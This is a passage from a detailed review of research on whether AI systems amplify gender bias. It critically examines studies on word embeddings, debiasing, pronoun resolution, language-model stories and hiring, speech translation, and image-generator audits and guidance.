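Suppose, with made-up numbers, that csPMI is −17, so $k$ is 1/4. If "nurse" is four times as likely near "woman" as near "man", the logarithm is about −1.39, and the score predicted from the text is −0.35. If the actual vector for "nurse" scores −0.60, the embedding associates the word with women more strongly than the text does. Subtracting the predicted score from the actual one is the same kind of comparison as in the cooking study, with vectors in place of predicted labels.

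The researchers trained word2vec on Wikipedia and averaged the scores over ten gendered pairs. They tested 68 stereotyped words, 164 words that are gendered by definition, and 200 other words picked at random from those that occur at least 10,000 times. Negative scores in the table indicate a female association, and the averages ignore the sign.

| | In the text | In the embedding |
|---|---|---|
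| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 |
| Average, stereotyped words | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| queen | −0.365 | −0.826 |
| king | 0.058 | 0.200 |
| Average, words gendered by definition | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| Average, other words | 0.125 | 0.119 |

Ordinary words were on average no more gendered in the embedding than in the text. Stereotyped words were on average over 75% more gendered in the embedding, and words such as "queen" were more than twice as gendered. Both increases are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

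The average obscures differences between individual words. "Doctor" leaned slightly towards women in Wikipedia by this measure, and the embedding weakened that association. "Architect" leaned slightly female in the text but male in the embedding. This is a reversal in the sense used for the baker photographs, but it counts as an increase in the average because the score's magnitude grew.

A more serious concern is that the researchers took the stereotyped words from Bolukbasi and colleagues' lists of analogies, which an embedding trained on Google News had generated. A word got onto those lists partly because its vector in that embedding was strongly gendered. Words selected this way would tend to look more gendered in another word2vec embedding than their counts suggest, even if embeddings did not generally exaggerate stereotypes. The researchers drew the 200 comparison words at random,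 so this problem doesn't affect those words. A fairer test would choose stereotyped words by human ratings alone, before anyone looked at an embedding.

The constants in the formula are also estimates. An error in them would change the size of $k$, but it would scale the predictions for all the words together, so it couldn't explain why one group became more gendered and another did not. The contrast between the groups is therefore more reliable than the size of any one increase. Bommasani and Liang's objection to principal component analysis doesn't apply here either, because this comparison used averages over the pairs.

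Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to what linguists call second-order similarity. Words have first-order similarity if they occur near each other, and second-order similarity if they occur near the same other words. "Toronto" and "Melbourne" have close vectors because people write similar things about both cities, even if few sentences mention both. In the same way, "nurse" may share many neighbours with female words, which would move its vector closer to theirs than it would be if only the times "nurse" occurs near "she" mattered. The paper offers no experiment to confirm this. According to Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) found that second-order effects contribute substantially to WEAT scores, which gives the explanation some support.

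If this explanation is right, whether the result is amplification depends on what counts as bias in the text. The shared neighbours are part of the text too, but direct counts of word pairs miss them. Such counts can also mislead, because writers tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times as common as "female nurse", and "female quarterback" many times as common as "male quarterback". A count of such phrases would make nursing look male. The embedding places "nurse" closer to "female", which is nearer to how people think of the job. Part of the gap that Ethayarajh and colleagues measured could therefore be a stereotype that Wikipedia does convey but that counts of word pairs miss.

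In *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, Rekabsaz and West (2018) reported a result in tension with the amplification finding. They used embedding models to reconstruct how often words appear together, and compared this first-order measure with ordinary vector similarity. The first-order measure matched American employment figures more closely and showed a more severe bias, especially towards women in a few occupations. Because the first-order values come from the models rather than directly from the text, this result doesn't directly contradict the amplification finding, but it suggests that vector similarity isn't always the more gendered measure.

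The evidence that static embeddings amplify gender bias comes mainly from one method, one corpus and 68 stereotyped words. It is decent evidence that word2vec strengthens some gender associations but leaves most words about as gendered as they were in the training data.

### Removing the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues also proposed a way to remove gender from words that shouldn't have any. For each such word, they subtract the part of its vector that lies along the gender direction $\vec g$ and scale the rest back to length 1:

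$$\vec w\,'=\frac{\vec w-(\vec w\cdot\vec g)\,\vec g}{\|\vec w-(\vec w\cdot\vec g)\,\vec g\|}$$

A second step adjusts pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word, such as "babysit", is equally close to both. Words like "queen" must keep their gender, so the method needs a list of exceptions. The researchers chose 218 words using dictionary definitions, and a program extended the list to 6,449.

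After the embedding was adjusted to reduce gender bias, crowd workers rated 6% of the top 150 analogies as stereotyped, down from 19%. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to …" changed from "nurse" to "physician", which is about as close as it can get, since the code doesn't allow "doctor" itself as an answer. The embedding's scores on standard quality tests hardly changed.

The list of exceptions was a weak point. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that it included "wolf cub" and "Au Lait" but not "godfather". They also checked whether existing analogies remained after the treatment, whereas the original test had generated new ones. Among strongly gendered analogies, 80.0% of the stereotyped ones remained, but only 16.5% of the appropriate ones did. Instead of using the list, they then treated only words that aligned better with pairs like doctor–midwife than with pairs like man–woman.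 This left 36.7% of the stereotyped analogies and 94.9% of the appropriate ones.

They also proved that subtraction gives the same result as training on text with no bias between the words in each chosen pair, provided that the vectors fit the text exactly and the method removes the full difference between those words. The guarantee covers only the chosen pairs, so removing the difference between "man" and "woman" could still leave a difference between "policeman" and "policewoman".

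Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed how much gender bias remains in practice after the gender component is removed. In a simplified example, each word has three numbers, and the first measures how far the word leans towards women. "Nurse" is at (0.48, 0.60, 0.64) and "receptionist" is at (0.48, 0.64, 0.60). Setting the first number to zero and rescaling gives about (0, 0.68, 0.73) and (0, 0.73, 0.68). "Nurse" is now further from "she", but its cosine with "receptionist" is still 0.998, so the two words remain neighbours.

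To test this on real embeddings, the researchers took the 500 most female and 500 most male words in the original vectors, leaving out words like "mother", and had a program sort them into two clusters without any information about gender. In another test, a program was shown which of 1,000 words had leaned female and which male, and then guessed the leaning of 4,000 others, half female and half male. The researchers also tested GN-GloVe, a method that trains new vectors with most of the gender information pushed into the last number of each vector, which users can drop.

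| | Google News, original | Google News, direction removed | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correct guesses | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

The more strongly an occupation was associated with women in the original embeddings, the fewer male-leaning words it had among its neighbours. Removing the gender direction only weakened this correlation from 0.747 to 0.606. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but doesn't determine it. They worry that programs that screen job applications could learn to favour one cluster of words over another without ever using "he" or "she".

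Some of this clustering may have little to do with gender. The most male words include "training camp" and "knee surgery", and the most female include "bra" and "diets". A program could separate many of these by distinguishing sport from clothes and health. Bolukbasi and colleagues made a similar point about "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean male but are related regardless of gender. The experiments show that a program can still recover gender from the treated vectors. They don't measure how much of the clustering gender caused, and they don't test amplification, because they compare the treated vectors with the original vectors and not with the training text.

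Results on other measures also raise doubts about such remedies. Bommasani and Liang applied a measure based on average similarities to eight debiased embeddings, four of them treated for gender bias. By this measure, Bolukbasi and colleagues' method reduced gender bias from 0.011 to 0.004. The other three gender treatments increased it, even though each had reduced the score it was designed to reduce. GN-GloVe, for example, raised it from 0.009 to 0.016.

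### Vectors that change with the sentence

From about 2018, models such as ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 replaced static embeddings with vectors that depend on the surrounding sentence, so "nurse" gets a different vector in "she is a nurse" than in "he is a nurse". Gender associations persisted in these vectors, and *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) found that ELMo's systematically encode gender. The evidence that these models still amplify bias is weaker. Bommasani and Liang found that GPT-2's internal vectors were more gender-biased than its training text, but they measured the text by counting words and the vectors with a trained classifier, so some of the gap may come from the difference in method. Text that GPT-2 generated was slightly less biased than its training text.

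## Language models and translation: tests of what systems write

Word vectors are an intermediate step in larger systems, and most people see only the text those systems produce. Researchers have tested such systems for gender bias since at least 2018. They began with programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to, and later tested chatbots, speech translation and tools that write and score résumés. Most of these tests compare the output with labour statistics, human answers or equal treatment of women and men, and only a few compare it with the training text.

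### Pronouns and occupations

In a sentence about a paramedic who performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late", "she" is the paramedic. If the ending is "even though she was already dead", "she" is the passenger. Replacing "she" with "he" changes neither answer. Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues wrote 120 sentence patterns of this kind for *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018), two for each of 60 occupations. They varied the pronoun and the other person mentioned to get 720 sentences, and a majority of crowd workers chose the intended answer on 718 of them.

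The researchers ran this test, called Winogender, on three programs. All three use the same table, compiled from 85 gigabytes of web news, which lists how often each English noun refers to a woman or a man. The researchers could therefore compare each program's choices with these frequencies as well as with American employment figures.

| Program | Different answer for "he" and "she" | Correlation with text | Correlation with employment |
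|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules | 68% of sentence pairs | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Statistical | 28% | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Neural network | 13% | 0.35 | 0.31 |

For some occupations, women's share of jobs differs widely from their share of mentions in text. Women hold 38.5% of manager jobs in the United States but account for only 5.18% of the mentions of managers in the noun table, and none of the three programs matched a female pronoun to "manager". Most of the drop from 38.5% to zero was already present in the text.

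The last step, from 5% to zero, is weak evidence of amplification. The test gave each program only four sentences with "she" and a manager, and in two of them "she" referred to the other person. The test also uses "she" as often as "he", so the share of "she" sentences in which a program links the pronoun to the manager is a different measure from women's share of the mentions.

WinoBias, a parallel test from *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution: Evaluation and Debiasing Methods* (2018), covers 40 occupations and uses labour statistics to decide which are stereotypically male or female. Rudinger and colleagues report that the paper reduced the bias by editing the counts in the noun table, or by adding training sentences with the genders swapped. This links the programs' errors to their data but doesn't show that the errors exceed the skew in the data. *WinoPron* (2024), a revision of Winogender,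 adds that the original test treats "he", "him" and "his" as interchangeable, although some forms are harder for programs than others. A wrong answer may also mean only that a program can't do the task.

Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, tested four language models on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late". They wrote 15 sentences, each in four versions with the occupations and pronouns swapped, and asked every model about each version three times. The models pointed out the ambiguity only 5% of the time. They were 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female occupation when the pronoun was female, and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male one when it was male. When the sentence included names, as in "Mary, the doctor", the models chose the person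 whose name matched the pronoun at least 97% of the time, so the stereotypes mattered mainly when the pronoun was ambiguous.

Kotek and colleagues conclude that the models amplify bias, but they compare the models' choices with people's ratings of occupations and American labour statistics rather than with the training data. The choices followed the ratings somewhat more closely than the statistics. When the pronoun was "she", the models chose female occupations more often, and male ones less often, than would be expected from either the ratings or the statistics.

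A guesser with perfect knowledge of the labour market could produce the same pattern. Suppose 90% of nurses and 40% of doctors are women, and the sentence offers no other clue. The probability that "she" refers to the nurse is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or 69%. A guesser who always gives the more likely answer will choose the nurse 100% of the time, although only 90% of nurses are women, and the doctor 0% of the time, although 40% of doctors are. The four models behaved much like this, giving the same answer all three times in 90% of cases.

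### Animals in children's stories

A made-up animal has no gender until the writer picks a pronoun, so stories about animals are a good test of which gender a model defaults to. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a story in which an animal announces that it must go somewhere. They used seven animals, four destinations and up to three levels of randomness per model, and collected 23,800 stories. A program found the pronouns that referred to the animal.

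The comparison figures come from The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), a data-journalism project that Walsh led. It counted the pronouns of more than 800 animals in about 300 popular children's books, and asked about 1,300 people to continue almost the same story that the models were given. The last column below shows the bias score towards men.

| Source | Male | Female | Neutral or no pronoun | Male share of gendered animals |
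|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's books | 66.1% | 31.3% | 2.6% | 68% |
| People in the survey | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% | 75% |
| OLMo 3 | 11.5% | 3.2% | 85.3% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.3% | 3.8% | 62.0% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 2.8% | 57.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 62.7% | 1.7% | 35.6% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.2% | 1.8% | 33.0% | 97% |
| Mistral Medium | 27.9% | 0.2% | 71.9% | 99% |
| All six models | 40.6% | 2.2% | 57.2% | 95% |

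Across all their stories, the models wrote about as many male animals as people did, but only a sixth as many female ones. The people surveyed wrote only about trips to the river, so the fairest comparison is with the models' river stories, where 31.6% of the animals were male and 2.8% were female. That is a smaller share of male animals than in people's stories. But 92% of the models' gendered animals were male, compared with 75% of people's, because the models used neutral wording in place of "she" far more often than in place of "he".

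Cats are the clearest example. People made them female more often than any other animal, but the models mostly used "it" or repeated "the cat". Dogs were female in only 19 of 3,400 stories and bears in 8. Changing the randomness of the models' output made little difference.

In an interview with UW News, *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh suggests that companies train their models to use neutral wording to avoid gender bias. The results fit her hypothesis but don't test it. Two models from the same company also differ widely, with male animals in 40% of GPT-4o's stories and 65% of GPT-5.1's.

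The survey is a reasonable guide to what people write without thinking about gender, but the participants were volunteers who follow The Pudding, and more of them were women than men. Neither the survey nor the set of books represents the models' training text, which includes much more than popular picture books. The study shows that five of the six models exaggerate a human default by a wide margin, and that OLMo 3 nearly matches it.

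### Age, résumés and hiring

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that women look younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, although the American census shows no systematic age difference between working women and men. Female celebrities on the film site IMDb are on average 6.5 years younger than male ones. In sales jobs, women are slightly older than men according to the census but appear younger in Google Images.

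The same association appears in nine language models. The more strongly GPT-2 Large, an early model from OpenAI, associates a social category with men, the more strongly it tends to associate that category with old age (a correlation of 0.87). As with the embeddings and employment figures, a correlation can't show whether the model exaggerates the bias in its training text.

Guilbeault and colleagues use "amplify" for two other effects. In an experiment with 459 people, searching Google for images of occupations strengthened the participants' own age-related gender bias. When ChatGPT wrote résumés, it made women younger and less experienced than men. It also rated older men higher, even when it started from the same information, according to Stanford's summary of the study (2025). Neither effect involves a comparison with the training text.

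A much larger résumé experiment, *Automating inequality?*, appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six language models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, an average of 60 per model for each occupation. The researchers assigned each applicant's gender at random, so consistent differences between women's and men's résumés must come from the gender in the prompt.

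After the researchers removed direct references to gender from the models' résumés, a classifier could still identify the intended gender 81% of the time. This test resembles the leakage test for photographs and captions, but it lacks a comparison with what people write. Résumés written by real women and men may also reveal gender, and only running the same test on those would show whether the models' résumés reveal more.

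When models then scored the applications, the average gap between women and men was close to zero. Women did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones. Because these opposite gaps cancel out, a tool can have almost no average gap even if it favours each gender in the jobs where that gender is already the majority. Suggested pay varied by occupation too. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) reports that the biases accumulate from résumé writing to screening.

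Asking the models to be gender-neutral left much of the bias in place. Giving them specific details of education and experience reduced bias in the writing more, presumably because the models had fewer details to make up. The results also depended on the model and on whether the prompt stated a gender or used a name. All the tests were in English and used the American labour market as their reference.

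Other hiring experiments found an overall preference for women. In Rozado's *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026), 22 models chose between matched candidates for 70 professions and favoured those with female names. Wang, Shen and Thaler tested 29 models on 177 occupations in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026). In an earlier version with 27 models, they report that women had an advantage over otherwise comparable men. In the title, "alignment" is the later training that makes a model follow instructions and its developer's values, and "amplifies" means that gender counts for more in the decision, not that the model exaggerates a preference for men.

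### Comparing output with the training text

A few developers publish the text their models learned from, so anyone can count the words in it. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, used the Pile, a public corpus on which the Pythia and GPT-J models were trained. They scored each word $w$ by how much more it is associated with "she" than with "he":

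$$\delta(w)=\text{PMI}(w,\text{she})-\text{PMI}(w,\text{he})$$

PMI, also used in the work on embeddings, measures how strongly two words are associated. The researchers kept only sentences, such as "We appreciate that she's here", in which every word had a PMI close to zero. They compared the probabilities that each of 28 models gave to the "she" and "he" versions of each sentence. A model counted as neutral if neither version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other.

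By this standard, the models were neutral on only 9 to 41% of sentences. For "We appreciate that she's here", 22 of the 28 models preferred "he". Tightening the limit on gendered words hardly changed the results, and neither using larger models nor removing duplicates from the training text consistently improved them.

Belem and colleagues expected a model that had learned its corpus well to show no preference in these sentences. But their score leaves out the base rate. Written out, it is

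$$\delta(w)=\log\frac{p(w\mid\text{she})}{p(w\mid\text{he})}$$

A word with a score of zero is as likely to appear near any given "she" as near any given "he". If the corpus contains three times as many uses of "he" as of "she", the word will still appear near "he" three times as often. If the Pile has about the same ratio of "he" to "she" as Wikipedia, a model that reproduced the Pile's text exactly would favour "he" by about three to one in a sentence without gendered words, and would fail the test.

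The base rate could explain much of the male preference on the WinoBias and Winogender sentences, but it can't explain the results on new sentences of up to five words that ChatGPT wrote for the study. The table shows the percentage of sentences where a model preferred "she" minus the percentage where it preferred "he".

| Model | Trained on the Pile | New short sentences | WinoBias | Winogender |
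|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | Yes | +21 | −55 | −46 |
| GPT-J 6B | Yes | +13 | −45 | −55 |
| OPT 6.7B | Partly | −51 | −62 | −46 |
| OLMo 7B | No | +48 | −72 | −67 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Unknown | −52 | −63 | −54 |

Pythia and GPT-J learned from the same text that Belem and colleagues counted, and both preferred "she" in the short sentences and "he" in the others. A general exaggeration of the male majority would push every set of sentences toward "he". The word counts ignore word order and the kind of text a sentence resembles, so they may be too crude to capture what the models learned. The researchers looked for patterns that might explain the preferences and found no obvious ones.

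Speech translation allows a closer comparison. A program translating "I have become a student" from English into Italian has to choose between "diventata" for a woman and "diventato" for a man. The English words don't indicate the speaker's gender, but the speaker's voice might. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) chose translation models trained on a single public dataset and counted how often each term's masculine and feminine forms occur in it.

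On average, the masculine form made up about 70% of the occurrences. Between 85 and 92% of the main model's feminine translations used a feminine form that was rarer than the masculine one, which would seldom happen if the model simply used the more common form of each term. A high share is expected, though, because the masculine form is more common for about nine terms in ten, so almost any feminine translation will be the rarer form. Rearranging the published counts gives a better test of how much the frequency of each term matters.

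| Into | Masculine share, training data | Masculine share, output | Feminine output, terms usually masculine in training | Feminine output, terms usually feminine in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 68% | 55% | 44% of 394 | 52% of 46 |
| French | 71% | 57% | 41% of 317 | 58% of 38 |
| Italian | 68% | 57% | 42% of 332 | 48% of 25 |

The model wrote feminine forms only slightly more often for terms that are usually feminine in its training data, and some of that difference may be due to chance or to who was speaking. The form it wrote depended far more on the speaker's voice. When the researchers blanked out the sound, the model was strongly biased toward masculine forms.

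The output was still too masculine for these speakers, even though it was 11 to 14 points less masculine than the training data and so appeared to dampen the bias. The model's accuracy figures imply that about half of the terms in the test should have been masculine. It got 91 to 94% of the masculine terms right and 77 to 81% of the feminine ones. A second type of model made less use of the speaker's voice and got only 39 to 50% of the feminine terms right. If half of its terms should also have been masculine, it used masculine forms for 61 to 69% of all terms, close to the proportion in its training data.

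### The claim that language models generally amplify bias

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that language models amplify bias, and that studies typically find larger effects in the models' output than in the training data or in the people who wrote it. They also argue that many biases grow with each generation of models.

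For gender, the comparison with people has some support because the animal stories fit it well, but the comparison with training data has much less support. The five works that Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite for their claim deal with dialect, judgements of faces, cognitive dissonance, moral decisions and image generators. The same researchers write that nearly all the research they review came from outsiders without access to the training data, and without that access nobody can show that a model exaggerates the bias in it. Where researchers have compared models with their training data for gender, the results are mixed. FitBERT's pronouns were slightly more skewed than Wikipedia's, GPT-2's generated text was slightly less biased than its training text, and the speech translators and the Pythia models don't closely follow the word counts in their training data.

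Most popular chatbots are trained on a secret corpus, then trained further on example conversations and ratings of their answers. Outside auditors see only the combined result. Suppose that 95% of the animals a chatbot gives a gender in its stories are male. The proportion in the corpus may also have been 95%. Alternatively, it may have been 70%, and the initial training raised it to 95%. A third possibility is that the initial training reproduced the 70%, and later training led the model to replace most uses of "she" with "it". Auditors would find the same 95% in all three cases, but only in the second would the initial training have amplified the bias, and the remedies would differ.

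Even without the training corpus, researchers can show whether gender changes the outcome by assigning it at random, as in the résumé experiment, and whether the bias is growing by repeating a test on successive versions of a model. A job applicant who gets a lower score because of her gender is worse off whichever stage of training caused it.

To separate the effects of different training stages, Marin-Llobet and colleagues want companies to share copies of a model saved throughout its training, along with the sources of its data. Researchers could then count how often an association appears in the corpus and test the model for it after each stage. Open models such as OLMo already make much of this possible. However, Finkley and colleagues tested only the finished version of OLMo 3, and Belem and colleagues assessed an earlier OLMo using word counts from the Pile rather than its own training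 corpus.

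## Image generators: audits, and experiments on the generation settings

Early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures from the web. Researchers can therefore compare the pictures it generates with its training pictures, which they can't do for most chatbots. They can also run the program themselves and change how it turns noise into a picture. Many audits instead compare the share of women in generated pictures with employment figures, but this can't show where an exaggeration arose.

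### Audits against employment figures

In the summer of 2025, *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* gave 13 commercial generators the same 75 prompts, each asking for one picture of a person at work. A third of the jobs were mostly male, a third mostly female and a third mixed. Two Amazon models refused a total of ten prompts, which left 965 pictures. An AI judge decided whether each picture showed a man, and a human rater agreed with it on 135 of 140 pictures.

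The audit scores each generator by how far its share of men lies from 50%, relative to the workforce:

$$\text{score}=\left(\frac{p_M-0.5}{p_L-0.5}-1\right)\times 100$$

Here $p_M$ is the share of men in the pictures and $p_L$ is their share in the workforce. The final score is the average of the results for mostly male and mostly female jobs.

| | Men, mostly male jobs | Men, mostly female jobs | Score |
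|---|---|---|---|
| American workforce | 81.1% | 17.0% | 0 |
| Gen-4 | 96% | 4% | +43.8% |
| GPT Image 1 | 96% | 16% | +25.6% |
| Titan Image Generator v2 | 75% | 20% | −14.3% |
| Nova Canvas | 64% | 37.5% | −58.5% |

Runway's Gen-4 exaggerated the American skew the most, by 43.8% of the distance from an even split, or about 14 percentage points. Amazon's Nova Canvas and Titan reduced the skew.

Each score is based on about 50 pictures, so a single picture typically moves it by about six points. GPT Image 1 and two versions of Google's Imagen 4 have identical scores because each drew 24 men in the 25 mostly male jobs and 4 in the 25 mostly female ones. The scores for Gen-4 and Nova Canvas are far enough from zero that chance is an unlikely explanation, but chance could explain Titan's. Titan refused to draw nine of the mostly male jobs, and two more men among its other 16 pictures would have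 changed its result from a reduction to an exaggeration. The workforce figures are also unreliable, because the audit asked four language models to look them up and took the median of their answers.

Across all 13 generators, men appeared in 93.0% of the pictures of mostly male jobs, about 12 points above their share of the workforce. For mostly female jobs, men appeared in 22.5% of the pictures and held 17.0% of the jobs, a difference that could be due to chance. These averages are inconsistent with the paper's statement that the generators showed too few men in mostly female jobs. In mixed jobs, men made up 68.3% of the people pictured and about half of the workforce. The generators as a group seem to draw too many men, rather than exaggerating stereotypes in both directions.

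A year later, *Newer Is Not Fairer* found a much larger surplus of men in four generations of Stable Diffusion. It covered 20 occupations, with five prompts per occupation and 20 pictures per prompt from each model, for a total of 8,000 pictures. The table breaks down the gap between women's share of the pictures and their share of American jobs. The figures for historically male occupations are derived from the published averages.

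| Model | Men in pictures | Gap, all occupations | Gap, historically male | Gap, historically female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 77.0% | −27.1 | −13.1 | −41.1 |
| SD 2.1 | 77.3% | −27.6 | −15.4 | −39.8 |
| SDXL | 81.0% | −31.2 | −16.5 | −45.9 |
| SD 3 Medium | 70.1% | −20.4 | −14.8 | −26.0 |

On average, the models under-represented women by 20 to 31 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 20 to 46, but the upper figure applies only to historically female occupations. The average combines two effects. In engineering, where most workers are men, under-representing women exaggerates the skew. In social work, where 82% of American workers are women, SD 2.1 drew women 22% of the time, which reverses the skew. Most of the average gap comes from occupations like social work, so calling the whole gap amplification of stereotypes would be misleading.

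The 46% reference figure for "cleaner" is doubtful because it combines janitors with maids, but this affects each model's average gap less than its gap for cleaners alone. Using the janitors' figure instead would shrink the average gap by less than one point, and using the maids' figure would widen it by about two. The 48% figure for "scientist" has a similar problem, since it covers both physicists (about 20% women) and psychologists (about 75%).

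Errors in the gender labels could matter more. The researchers labeled gender with DeepFace, a program trained mainly on real photographs, and one of them checked 50 of the labels by hand. Two were wrong, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%. If most of the errors were women labeled as men, they would explain part of the gap, but not a reversal as large as the one in social work.

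In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) generated 21,140 pictures with five models, including Midjourney v6.1 and DALL-E 3, and found no overall increase in gender bias relative to German employment statistics. In technical and engineering jobs, four of the five models showed a weaker male skew than the statistics. The comparison is coarse because the German figures cover broad sectors that only roughly match the 151 occupations in the prompts. The study also used more varied prompts, some of which described the work without naming the job or asked for a group of people.

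### Prompts and captions

Seshadri and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of 62 occupations with pictures from its training data. For each occupation, they searched LAION's captions and sampled 500 of the matching pictures, then generated 500 pictures for each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of a dentist". They used CLIP, a program that matches pictures with text, to classify gender in both sets, and kept only pictures with a single face and a confident classification.

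For each occupation, they calculated

$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

where $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and $T$ the percentage in the training pictures. They left out occupations that leaned one way in training and the other way in the output. On average, Stable Diffusion 1.4 appeared to amplify the bias by 12.57 points.

But 59.5% of the captions in the training data state the person's gender, while the prompts never do. Captions also mention gender more often when it is unexpected. They state it for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones.

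Suppose there are 100 training pictures of mechanics, 20 of them women. At those rates, about 56 of the pictures of men and 6 of the pictures of women have captions without gendered words, so women make up about 10% of this group. A generator that produces 10% women for "a photo of a mechanic" therefore matches the training pictures whose captions most resemble the prompt, although it appears to halve women's share when compared with all 100 pictures.

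The same word can also refer to different jobs in captions and prompts. Many training captions containing "president" describe the head of a company or a club, but the prompt "A photo of the face of a president" mostly produces images of heads of state.

Seshadri and colleagues corrected for these differences in two ways, first separately and then together. They removed the captions with gendered words, and they replaced the random sample with the 500 captions closest in wording to each prompt.

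| Training pictures used for comparison | SD 1.4 | SD 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| No gendered words | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Wording closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Both | 4.35 | 3.59 |

For SD 1.4, the two corrections together removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification. The remaining amplification depended heavily on the prompt. It was 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of" but only 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of", and the smaller figure could have been due to chance. For attorneys, the portrait prompt produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

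When the researchers then used the training captions themselves as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points. This is partly because most captions state the gender, and the generator depicted the stated gender 98.4% of the time. Captions without gendered words are the better test, and for these amplification was 2.05 points. Both figures are small, but neither is likely to be due to chance alone.

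These corrections explain where much of the gap comes from, but they don't change the generated pictures. Someone who types "a photo of a mechanic" still gets a smaller share of women than the training pictures of mechanics contain. The corrections also rely on a program that measures how similar two texts are, and that program may have gender biases.

### How guidance works

Generators such as Stable Diffusion make a picture by removing noise in many small steps. They usually apply guidance, a setting that makes the picture match the prompt more strongly:

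1. The program starts with pure random noise.
2. A network estimates what to remove, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty prompt.
3. The program subtracts the empty-prompt estimate from the prompted one, multiplies the difference by the guidance scale $s$, and adds the result to the empty-prompt estimate.
4. It removes some of the estimated noise and returns to the second step, often a few dozen times.

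In symbols, the combined estimate is

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{empty}}+s\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}-\epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

At a guidance scale of 1, the empty-prompt estimates cancel out and the program follows the prompted estimate. Higher scales exaggerate the difference between the two estimates. If "a photo of an engineer" makes a man more likely than an empty prompt does, a higher scale pushes the picture further towards a man. The default scale is 7.5 for SD 1.5, 7.0 for SD 3 and 4.0 for FLUX.2, a newer generator.

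In an idealised form, with gender as the only thing that varies, guidance changes the odds of a man as follows:

$$\frac{P_s(\text{man})}{P_s(\text{woman})}=\left(\frac{P(\text{man}\mid\text{prompt})}{P(\text{woman}\mid\text{prompt})}\right)^{s}\left(\frac{P(\text{man})}{P(\text{woman})}\right)^{1-s}$$

Suppose the model draws men 70% of the time with the prompt and 50% without it. The odds with the prompt are 70 to 30, or 2.33, and the odds without it are 1. At a scale of 3, the new odds are 2.33 cubed times 1, or about 12.7. The images are then about 93% men, although the model's own probabilities haven't changed.

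The result also depends on what the model draws with an empty prompt, as these examples at a scale of 3 show.

| Men, empty prompt | Men, with prompt | Men, after guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 93% |
| 50% | 30% | 7% |
| 40% | 70% | 97% |
| 40% | 30% | 15% |
| 40% | 45% | 55% |

When the empty prompt gives equal numbers of men and women, guidance affects both genders equally. When the empty prompt gives 60% women, guidance raises the share of men in a job from 70% to 97%, but raises the share of women in a job only from 70% to 85%. In the last row, guidance changes a job from a majority of women to a majority of men, because 45% men is still more than the empty prompt gives.

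Real generators follow this formula only approximately. In *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) proved that guidance acts differently on two standard samplers (the procedures that remove the noise) and that neither produces the idealised distribution.

### Experiments with known data

To isolate the effect of guidance, *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained a small generator on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The digits stood for occupations and the colours for gender. The share of red rose in even steps across the digits, from 20% to 80%. Without guidance, the shares in the generated pictures differed from those in the training data by about 2 percentage points. The gap widened as the guidance scale rose, with about two thirds of the increase between the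 two lowest settings.

The researchers also tried an older form of guidance, in which a separate classifier steers the generator. When they trained the classifier on data with the colours reversed, the colours in the same generator's images shifted in the opposite direction. The classifier therefore determined the direction of the shift, even though the generator had learned the original proportions.

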